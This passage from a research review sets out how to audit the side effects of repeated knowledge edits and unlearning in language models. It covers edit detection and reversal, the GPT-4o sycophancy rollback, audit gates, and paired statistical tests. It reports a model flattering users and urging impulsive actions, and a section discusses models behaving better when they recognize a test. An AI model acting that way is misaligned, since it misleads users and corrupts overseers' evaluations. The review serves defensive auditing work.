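*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) measures how much each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks contribute to the old and new answers, before and after an edit. It does this only for the edited fact, so it can't reveal changes elsewhere.

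Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, trained a layer of the model to name an edit's new answer from the edited matrix alone. It was right 88% to 99% of the time on relations seen in training. They also undid many edits, without knowing what the edits were, by deleting the matrix's largest singular components. This restored the original answer in 94% of cases in GPT-2 XL but at most 63% in Qwen2.5 7B. Most of these tests used single edits. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) studies reversal in models with accumulated ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits.

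Different edits may share part of their mechanism. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that sets the same small share of the edited weights to zero for every fact. In GPT-2 XL, a mask covering 10% of the edited layer restored the model's preference for the original answer in 82% of ROME edits not used to train the mask. For MEMIT, with 1,000 facts edited at once, a mask covering 4.5% of one layer did so for 74%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits write an exaggerated signal that draws too much attention in later layers, which suppresses the old fact instead of erasing it. If so, many edits could leave a common trace.

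The one close test on removals is *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which used an ordinary crosscoder to compare three models before and after RMU removed hazardous knowledge. A language model described the features that had changed and sorted them into subjects. These matched the MMLU subjects on which scores had fallen with 92% to 98% accuracy, against 47% for random guessing.

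This shows that a crosscoder trained on unrelated text can detect the effects of a removal. But the correct answers came from a benchmark, so the test covered only losses that a benchmark already reveals. The scoring is also doubtful in a second experiment, on a model trained on insecure code, because random guessing had a precision of 100%. This suggests that nearly every subject counted as affected.

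*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends feature-based audits of unlearning to diffusion language models. It selects features that are more active on the text to be forgotten than on the text to be kept, and uses random features and random directions as controls.

### One edit, and a thousand

Unlike fine-tuning, ROME changes only one matrix in one layer, so activations before that layer stay the same and an auditor who reads them will find nothing. The middle layer is usually late enough. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, ROME changes layer 17 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 of 32 in Llama 2. Reading after the last edited layer also captures the combined effect of all the changes, which matters because Anand found that no single layer's change produced the harm.

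ROME's formula shows what the average difference would contain. At the edited layer, edit i moves the output for any input along one fixed direction, Λᵢ. Averaged over many texts, N edits give

$$\bar\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar c_i\,\Lambda_i$$

where c̄ᵢ is the average overlap between edit i's key and the keys in the text. With one edit, the result points along Λ₁, toward the new answer. It may be very small, because ROME is designed to disturb ordinary text as little as possible, but Patchscope and steering can scale it up.

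Suppose instead that 1,000 edits make equally large, mutually perpendicular contributions. The cosine between the average contribution and any one of them is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, so no individual edit would be readable from the average. With ten edits, the cosine would be about 0.32.

The result changes if the edits' contributions share a direction. If each contribution is one unit long and has a shared part of one tenth of a unit in the same direction, then over 1,000 edits the shared parts add up to 100 units, while the rest add up to about 32. The average then has a cosine of about 0.95 with the shared direction. Activation differences might therefore reveal a general drift, such as the turn toward Soviet and Albanian politics that Pope and colleagues found after ten edits, even if they reveal none of the edited facts. This requires the shared parts to have mostly the same sign, because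 with random signs they would cancel too.

Some side effects, such as the smaller spread of scores in Anand's edited models, might not appear in any average. The average squared size of the differences splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2 = \|\bar\delta\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\delta-\bar\delta\|^2$$

The published method for reading activation differences uses only their average, so it can miss a change that shifts activations in opposite directions on different inputs. Diff Mining has a similar limitation, because a token must become more likely in many contexts to reach its final list, and 1,000 edits may each favor a different answer in only a few contexts.

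## Designing a side-effect audit

Behavioral tests, open-ended comparisons of answers and internal comparisons each detect changes that the others miss, so a developer who edits a model repeatedly needs all three, along with rules set in advance for acting on the results. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why the rules matter. The update, which was made by training rather than editing, passed its pre-launch tests but changed the model's behavior in a way those tests did not measure.

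### The GPT-4o rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

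Most of OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to let problems such as deception or a changed personality block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the other numbers look good.

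This is the company's own account, and it includes no test scores. A sycophancy test might well have caught the problem, but it would not catch the next side effect that nobody thought to test for. The testers' doubts had no fixed weight in the decision, so they were easy to overrule once the other results were in.

### How organizations audit updates now

People outside a company often can't tell whether its model has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine providers on what they disclose. All nine give their models dated or versioned names, and seven publish quantitative safety results, but none lets an outsider confirm that the model answering requests is the one described in those results. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model. Abraham and Bucknall propose that new capabilities, measured drift in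 behavior and changes to a system's components should each trigger disclosure or a new evaluation.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that evidence from fairness audits expires whenever the provider changes the model. It advises organizations to record which version answered each request and to start a new audit when a provider announces a redirect or retires a version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several Claude models by hand on coding tasks. Database and login functions stayed stable across versions, while tasks with structured output often broke. One database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change to the infrastructure as the cause, though random variation in the model's output could also explain a single failure.

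Some regulators already accept changes that a developer declares in advance. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, cite the EU's AI Act, which exempts such changes from a new assessment, and the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices. Both presuppose evidence that the update changed only what the developer declared, so Usama and Qadir built a test for this. The developer commits to a scope before training, and the auditor then measures how many decisions change outside it.

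Most updates failed badly. Training Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA on 2,000 medical questions changed 9.9% of its answers on other subjects, even though its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points. Training it on 400 false CounterFact facts changed 98% of its decisions outside the edits' scope. Accuracy fell by 68 points in that case, which made the damage easy to see. Mixing in 400 true facts cut the changes to 12.1% but made the edits much less effective.

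### Before the first edit

This section proposes a new audit for repeated edits or removals. It combines methods from the experiments described above, and nobody has tested the combination.

The auditor first saves the unedited model, the test prompts, the scoring rules and the software settings, and keeps them fixed. The judge model must stay fixed too, because the number of validated differences in Pope and colleagues' edited model depended heavily on the judge. If the judge is hosted, the auditor should request a dated version, since a general name may later point to a different model. The developer also writes down which answers the edits should change, so that nobody can revise the intended scope after seeing the results.

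The audit needs two sets of factual probes. One set shares no subjects with the edits, as in Anand's experiment, and tests whether damage has reached unrelated knowledge. The other covers other facts about the edited subjects, where Takahashi and colleagues found most of ROME's damage. The two sets need separate scores, because an average could hide heavy losses in the second.

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a persistent set of prompts and a fresh one. With the persistent set, auditors can compare answers to the same prompt across updates. The fresh set guards against tuning, because a developer who adjusts the edits until the model passes on the persistent set may have fixed its behavior only on those prompts.

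### Cheap alarms after every batch

An audit should first compare the edited model's perplexity with the unedited model's, because perplexity nearly tripled in Anand's gentle LoRA run while the MMLU score stayed the same. A threshold of a 10% rise would have flagged that run and the MEMIT run (up 17%) but not the matched noise (up 1%). Those figures come from one model, so developers should measure how much perplexity varies in their own model before choosing a threshold.

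The second alarm compares the flip rate on a fixed set of questions with the rate between two runs of the unedited model. The third measures locality separately for each group, because one MEND experiment weakened GPT-J's correct answers about East Asian people far more than those about white people.

A fourth alarm needs no answer key. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the edited model's probabilities p₁ have moved from the unedited model's p₀:

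$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1)=\sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_1(v)}$$

Usama and Qadir prove that a model's choice among fixed options can change only if this divergence is at least g²/2, where g is the gap in probability between the top two options before the update. If the top option has a probability of 0.6 and the next has 0.2, g is 0.4, and the choice can't change unless the divergence is at least 0.08. Across 256 trained models, the average divergence outside the declared scope had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the share of decisions that changed there. An auditor can compute the divergence on any unlabeled prompts in the right format.

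Someone should also read a few free-form answers after each batch. The MEMIT-edited models that wrote random punctuation kept respectable TruthfulQA scores, but a glance at their text would have revealed the problem.

### Behavior panels at fixed gates

Larger tests run after 10, 100 and 1,000 edits, before every release, and whenever an alarm goes off. Ten edits is early enough to catch the persona changes in Llama 3, and by 100 edits confidence in new answers had fallen close to chance in Reddy and Kuo's test. For removals, the larger tests should run after every request, because one of Tang and Khanna's models seemed to work normally after two requests and collapsed at the third.

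| Panel | What to score separately | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Calibration error and signed score | Llama 2's chat model had a smaller error after ROME edits, although its confidence had shifted |
| Judging evidence | Acceptance of genuine updates and of false claims | LoRA moved Qwen toward its memory, and MEMIT moved it toward the passages |
| Refusals | Harmful and harmless requests, in each category | Mistral lost 30 points on safety while the untargeted average fell by about 6 |
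| Truthfulness | Free-form and multiple-choice answers; responses to valid and baseless corrections | An intervention against sycophancy also made models reject reliable corrections |
| Persona | Free-form answers to varied prompts | A yes-or-no persona test barely moved after ten ROME edits |

These panels cover only known risks, so each gate also includes an open search in which one language model proposes differences and another checks them on new answers. The prompts should include ordinary user requests. Kempf and colleagues used such requests to compare two Gemini versions and found changes that Google had not documented. Simple counts confirmed the main changes. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

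An automated investigator must have the option to report no difference, because otherwise it would have to present ordinary variation as a finding. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, the investigating model has up to ten turns to question the two models being compared. It must then either cite specific evidence of a validated difference or report that there was none.

If the weights are available, the auditor also compares the models' internals, because comparing answers failed to reveal that one fine-tuned model assumed its user was a woman. The auditor should take activation differences from a layer after the last edited one, and run Diff Mining in both directions to catch losses as well as gains. These methods are untested on fact-edited models, so their results are better used to choose further questions than to pass or fail a model.

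### Controls and edit order

The first control is to rerun the whole audit on the unedited model. When Usama and Qadir changed only how the prompts were grouped, 0.7% of Qwen's multiple-choice answers changed and 0.9% of Llama's did. In open-ended chat, the same change altered the substance of 11% to 21% of responses. Comparing answers one by one therefore works for short decisions but not for conversation, where it is better to compare whole groups of answers, as Pope and colleagues do.

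The second control is the unedited model with random noise added to its weights. Noise that matches the edits only in size is too weak a comparison, so the auditor should increase the noise until the model's perplexity matches the edited model's. This control is useless if the edited model has collapsed. For example, Anand's aggressive LoRA edits broke Mistral, and so did the noise matched to them.

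Before relying on an editing method, a developer should apply the same edits in at least three different orders, because the harm in Mistral varied threefold when only the order changed. Repeating a run in the same order would reveal little about MEMIT or AlphaEdit, which calculate the same update each time from the same inputs.

### Rules for stopping and rolling back

The developer sets these rules before the first edit and names the person who can override them:

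- If the model collapses or fails a gate, editing stops and the developer restores the last checkpoint that passed.
- If a tester reports an unexplained change, someone builds a test for it before release, which is the step missing from the GPT-4o launch.
- If an alarm goes off but the panels pass, editing may continue, with the next gate after half as many edits.

Restoring a saved checkpoint is safer than trying to reverse the edits, because reversal recovered the original answer in at most 63% of cases in Qwen2.5 7B. Restoration may still take time, as it did when OpenAI needed about 24 hours to fully roll GPT-4o back to an earlier version. In the meantime, the company reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

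An engineer can find a harmful edit by reapplying half of the edits made since the last good checkpoint, testing the model, and repeating the process with whichever half causes the problem. Seven rounds are enough to find one bad edit among 100. The search will fail if the harm comes from many small disturbances that add up, in which case the engineer needs a different method or fewer edits.

### A paired test of 500 refusals

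Suppose an auditor sends a model the same 500 dangerous requests before and after editing. The unedited model refuses 450 of them. The edited model answers 30 of those 450 and refuses 10 that the unedited model answered. The refusal rate falls by only 4 points, from 90% to 86%, but the outcome changes for 40 requests, or 8%.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the flips. If editing had no overall effect, a flip would be equally likely in either direction. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

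$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(30-10)^2}{40}=10$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0016. An exact calculation, which asks how often 40 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10, gives 0.0022.

An auditor who treated the two refusal rates as separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.05. That would overstate the uncertainty, because the requests were the same both times. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends the paired test for compressed models. With about 20,000 questions, the test could detect a 0.3-point accuracy loss in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. That model would have passed two common rules of thumb, a limit of 2 points on lost accuracy and 5% on flips.

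Kübler and colleagues also argue against judging a model by its flip rate. Rerunning an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B flipped 1.3% of its scores, and changing the hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%. Two compressed versions had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second was significantly less accurate than the original.

Their argument holds when the only question is whether the model has become less accurate. A side-effect audit also has to detect changes that cancel out. If the model started answering 20 dangerous requests it used to refuse and started refusing 20 requests it used to answer, McNemar's statistic would be zero. The audit should therefore report the number of flips in each direction as well as the net change.

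### When there are 60 tests

Five panels with 12 categories each would produce 60 tests. If editing had changed nothing, about three tests would still have p-values below the usual 0.05 limit by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides that limit by the number of tests, giving 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. The refusal result has a p-value of 0.0016, which is above the corrected limit.

The result can still count as a finding in several situations. If the auditor had named the test beforehand as one of five main tests, its limit would be 0.05/5 = 0.01. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the share of false discoveries, is also less strict. Its limit for the second-smallest of 60 p-values is (2/60) × 0.05, or about 0.0017, so the result would pass if one other test had a smaller p-value. With the exact p-value of 0.0022, two others would have to be smaller. The auditor could also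 repeat the test on 500 new requests. As a single test planned in advance, the repeat would only have to meet the ordinary 5% limit.

Even without any of these, the developer shouldn't assume there was no loss. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. If the rules allow a loss of at most 2 points, the developer hasn't shown that the model meets them. The Bonferroni correction limits false alarms, but for dangerous requests, missing a real loss may be the worse error.

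How an auditor combines categories also affects what the audit can find. Kübler and colleagues compare pooling all the flips, testing the single largest drop, and combining the separate p-values by Fisher's method. Pooling was the most sensitive when every task got slightly worse, and testing the largest drop was best when only one task did. Testing the largest drop therefore suits Mistral's refusals, because most of the untargeted loss was in one category.

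### No significant change is not the same as no change

A small test can miss a large loss. Suppose an auditor uses only 50 requests, and the model loses three refusals and gains one. The net loss is again 4 points, but the exact p-value is 0.63. The confidence interval runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 12, so the result is consistent with both no harm and serious harm.

To show that a model is close enough to the original, the auditor has to choose the largest acceptable loss m in advance and then show that the true loss is probably smaller. If a share f of the outcomes flips and there is no true net loss, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing, at a 5% error rate, is about

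$$N \approx \frac{6.2\,f}{m^2}$$

If 8% of prompts flip, testing a 3-point limit requires about 550 prompts, and testing a 2-point limit requires about 1,240. Each category with its own limit needs that many prompts, far more than many published refusal tests contain.

Rare failures raise the same problem. If a model fails none of 300 independent trials, the highest failure rate p still consistent with that result at the 95% level satisfies

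$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.01$$

A clean result therefore still allows about one failure in 100 requests, or 10,000 in a million.

Repeated checking makes a false pass more likely, because an auditor who stops at the first passing result will sometimes stop after a chance run of good samples. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, the true rate of unwanted changes was exactly 2%, the audit's limit. Recalculating an ordinary confidence bound after every five samples wrongly passed 33% of the models, instead of the intended 5%. Their own test, which allows for repeated checks, wrongly passed 3.3%. If no unwanted changes appear, it needs 172 samples to certify a 2% limit, compared with 149 for a single planned check.

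### Small losses that add up

Suppose a model is updated 20 times and its refusal rate drops by 1 point each time. If the audit allows a drop of up to 2 points from the previous version, all 20 updates pass, even though the rate has dropped 20 points in total. If the same limit applied to the total drop from the unedited model, the third update would exceed it.

The loss from a single update may also be too small to detect. With 500 prompts, if 8% of the results flip, the standard error of the change is about 1.3 points, which is larger than the loss from one update. The total loss over repeated updates soon grows well beyond this error.

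*RADE* measures drift between consecutive versions, for example as the share of requests that go from answered to refused. That comparison helps locate the update that caused a problem, but a limit on total change has to be measured against the unedited model. If the developer later accepts some of the changes as improvements, the auditor should record them as exceptions and keep the unedited model as the reference.

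Usama and Qadir prove that the total share of decisions changed outside all the declared scopes is at most the sum of the shares changed by each update. Twenty updates that each pass a 2% limit could together change up to 40%. When Usama and Qadir applied four LoRA updates in a row (medical, legal, a news-labeling rule and factual edits), the total reached 19.0% in Qwen and 41.1% in Llama. In another order, Qwen's total peaked at 56.3%.

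A training term that holds the model's answers to unlabeled prompts close to the original model's kept the totals to 4.3% and 5.8%. Part of that improvement came from the edits taking hold less well. The prompts also have to be in the format the developer wants to protect. In a separate experiment on a small Qwen model, multiple-choice prompts protected multiple-choice answers but did little for written ones.

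### Cost and unreliable judges

The open search costs only about 10 cents per proposed difference. Token counts from Pope and colleagues imply that the 200 ratings behind each one accounted for less than 2 cents of that. Doubling the ratings would therefore raise the price to about 12 cents, and it would lower the smallest AUC that can pass their strictest threshold from 0.64 to 0.60. At 12 cents each, with 200 proposed differences per search, 20 searches would cost about $480 in fees. That is enough for four gates, each with three edit orders and two controls. The estimate excludes the computing time to generate the answers and the staff time to check them.

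An auditor can save computing time on the frequent alarms by dropping questions whose answers rarely flip. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 questions contained 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. The full set should still run at the gates, because an edit can make the model miss a question it always got right before.

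Errors by a judge model can hide a real change. Suppose the judge in the 500-request example independently mislabels 10% of refusals and 10% of answers. The expected net loss shrinks from 20 requests to 16, while the number of apparent flips rises from 40 to about 116. McNemar's statistic falls from 10 to about 2.2, and the p-value rises from 0.0016 to about 0.14. A judge that repeats a mistake on similar replies would add fewer false flips, but it could miss a whole category of changes.

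Auditors should therefore hide from the judge which model wrote each reply, and check a sample of its labels by hand, including labels for replies it scored as unchanged. A second judge can also help. In Pope and colleagues' tests of the edited model, other judges ranked the proposed differences in a similar order to the main judge, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.91. But the judges often disagreed about which differences were strongest, so a finding that only one judge supports needs further checking. Where software can count the behavior directly, as with tables or refusal phrases, the count is a useful check on the judge.

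### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Comparing the edited model with the unedited one removes this problem only if both recognize the test equally often and change their behavior in the same way when they do. An edit could change either, so a model might look safer after editing only because it recognizes tests more often.

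Another reason to include ordinary user requests is that they are harder for a model to recognize as tests than lists of dangerous questions. If a model writes out its reasoning, the auditor can count how often each version mentions being tested and compare its behavior in those cases with the rest. A large difference would cast doubt on the scores, but even without one, the model may have noticed the tests and not written that down.

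Internal comparisons may help here because they don't rely on the text the model generates. Diff Mining, for instance, found traces of beliefs that a model had learned to hide. An auditor can also sample real conversations after release, with users' consent, and score them by the same rules.

### Would retraining or retrieval make editing unnecessary?

For many purposes, a developer may not need to edit the model. Cohen and colleagues got better results by putting a new fact in the prompt than by changing the weights, and Slocum and colleagues found that training on documents produced firmer beliefs than editing with AlphaEdit. A company that retrains its models regularly could add new facts during retraining and use retrieval in the meantime.

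Both options still require an audit. The GPT-4o problem came from training, and so did the changed answers in Usama and Qadir's medical models. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, but its results depend on the documents and how the model evaluates them. Even Anand's unedited model often made errors when most of its documents were misleading. Retrieval also can't remove dangerous knowledge already in the weights.

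The size of an update's side effects depends on the method. Usama and Qadir found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics changed only 0.8% of Qwen 7B's multiple-choice answers on other subjects and 2.0% of Llama 8B's, compared with 9.9% and 15.9% for medical training with LoRA. But the reinforcement learning hardly improved the models' mathematics, because both were already good at it. A developer choosing between editing and retraining should compare their side effects when both achieve the intended change equally well.
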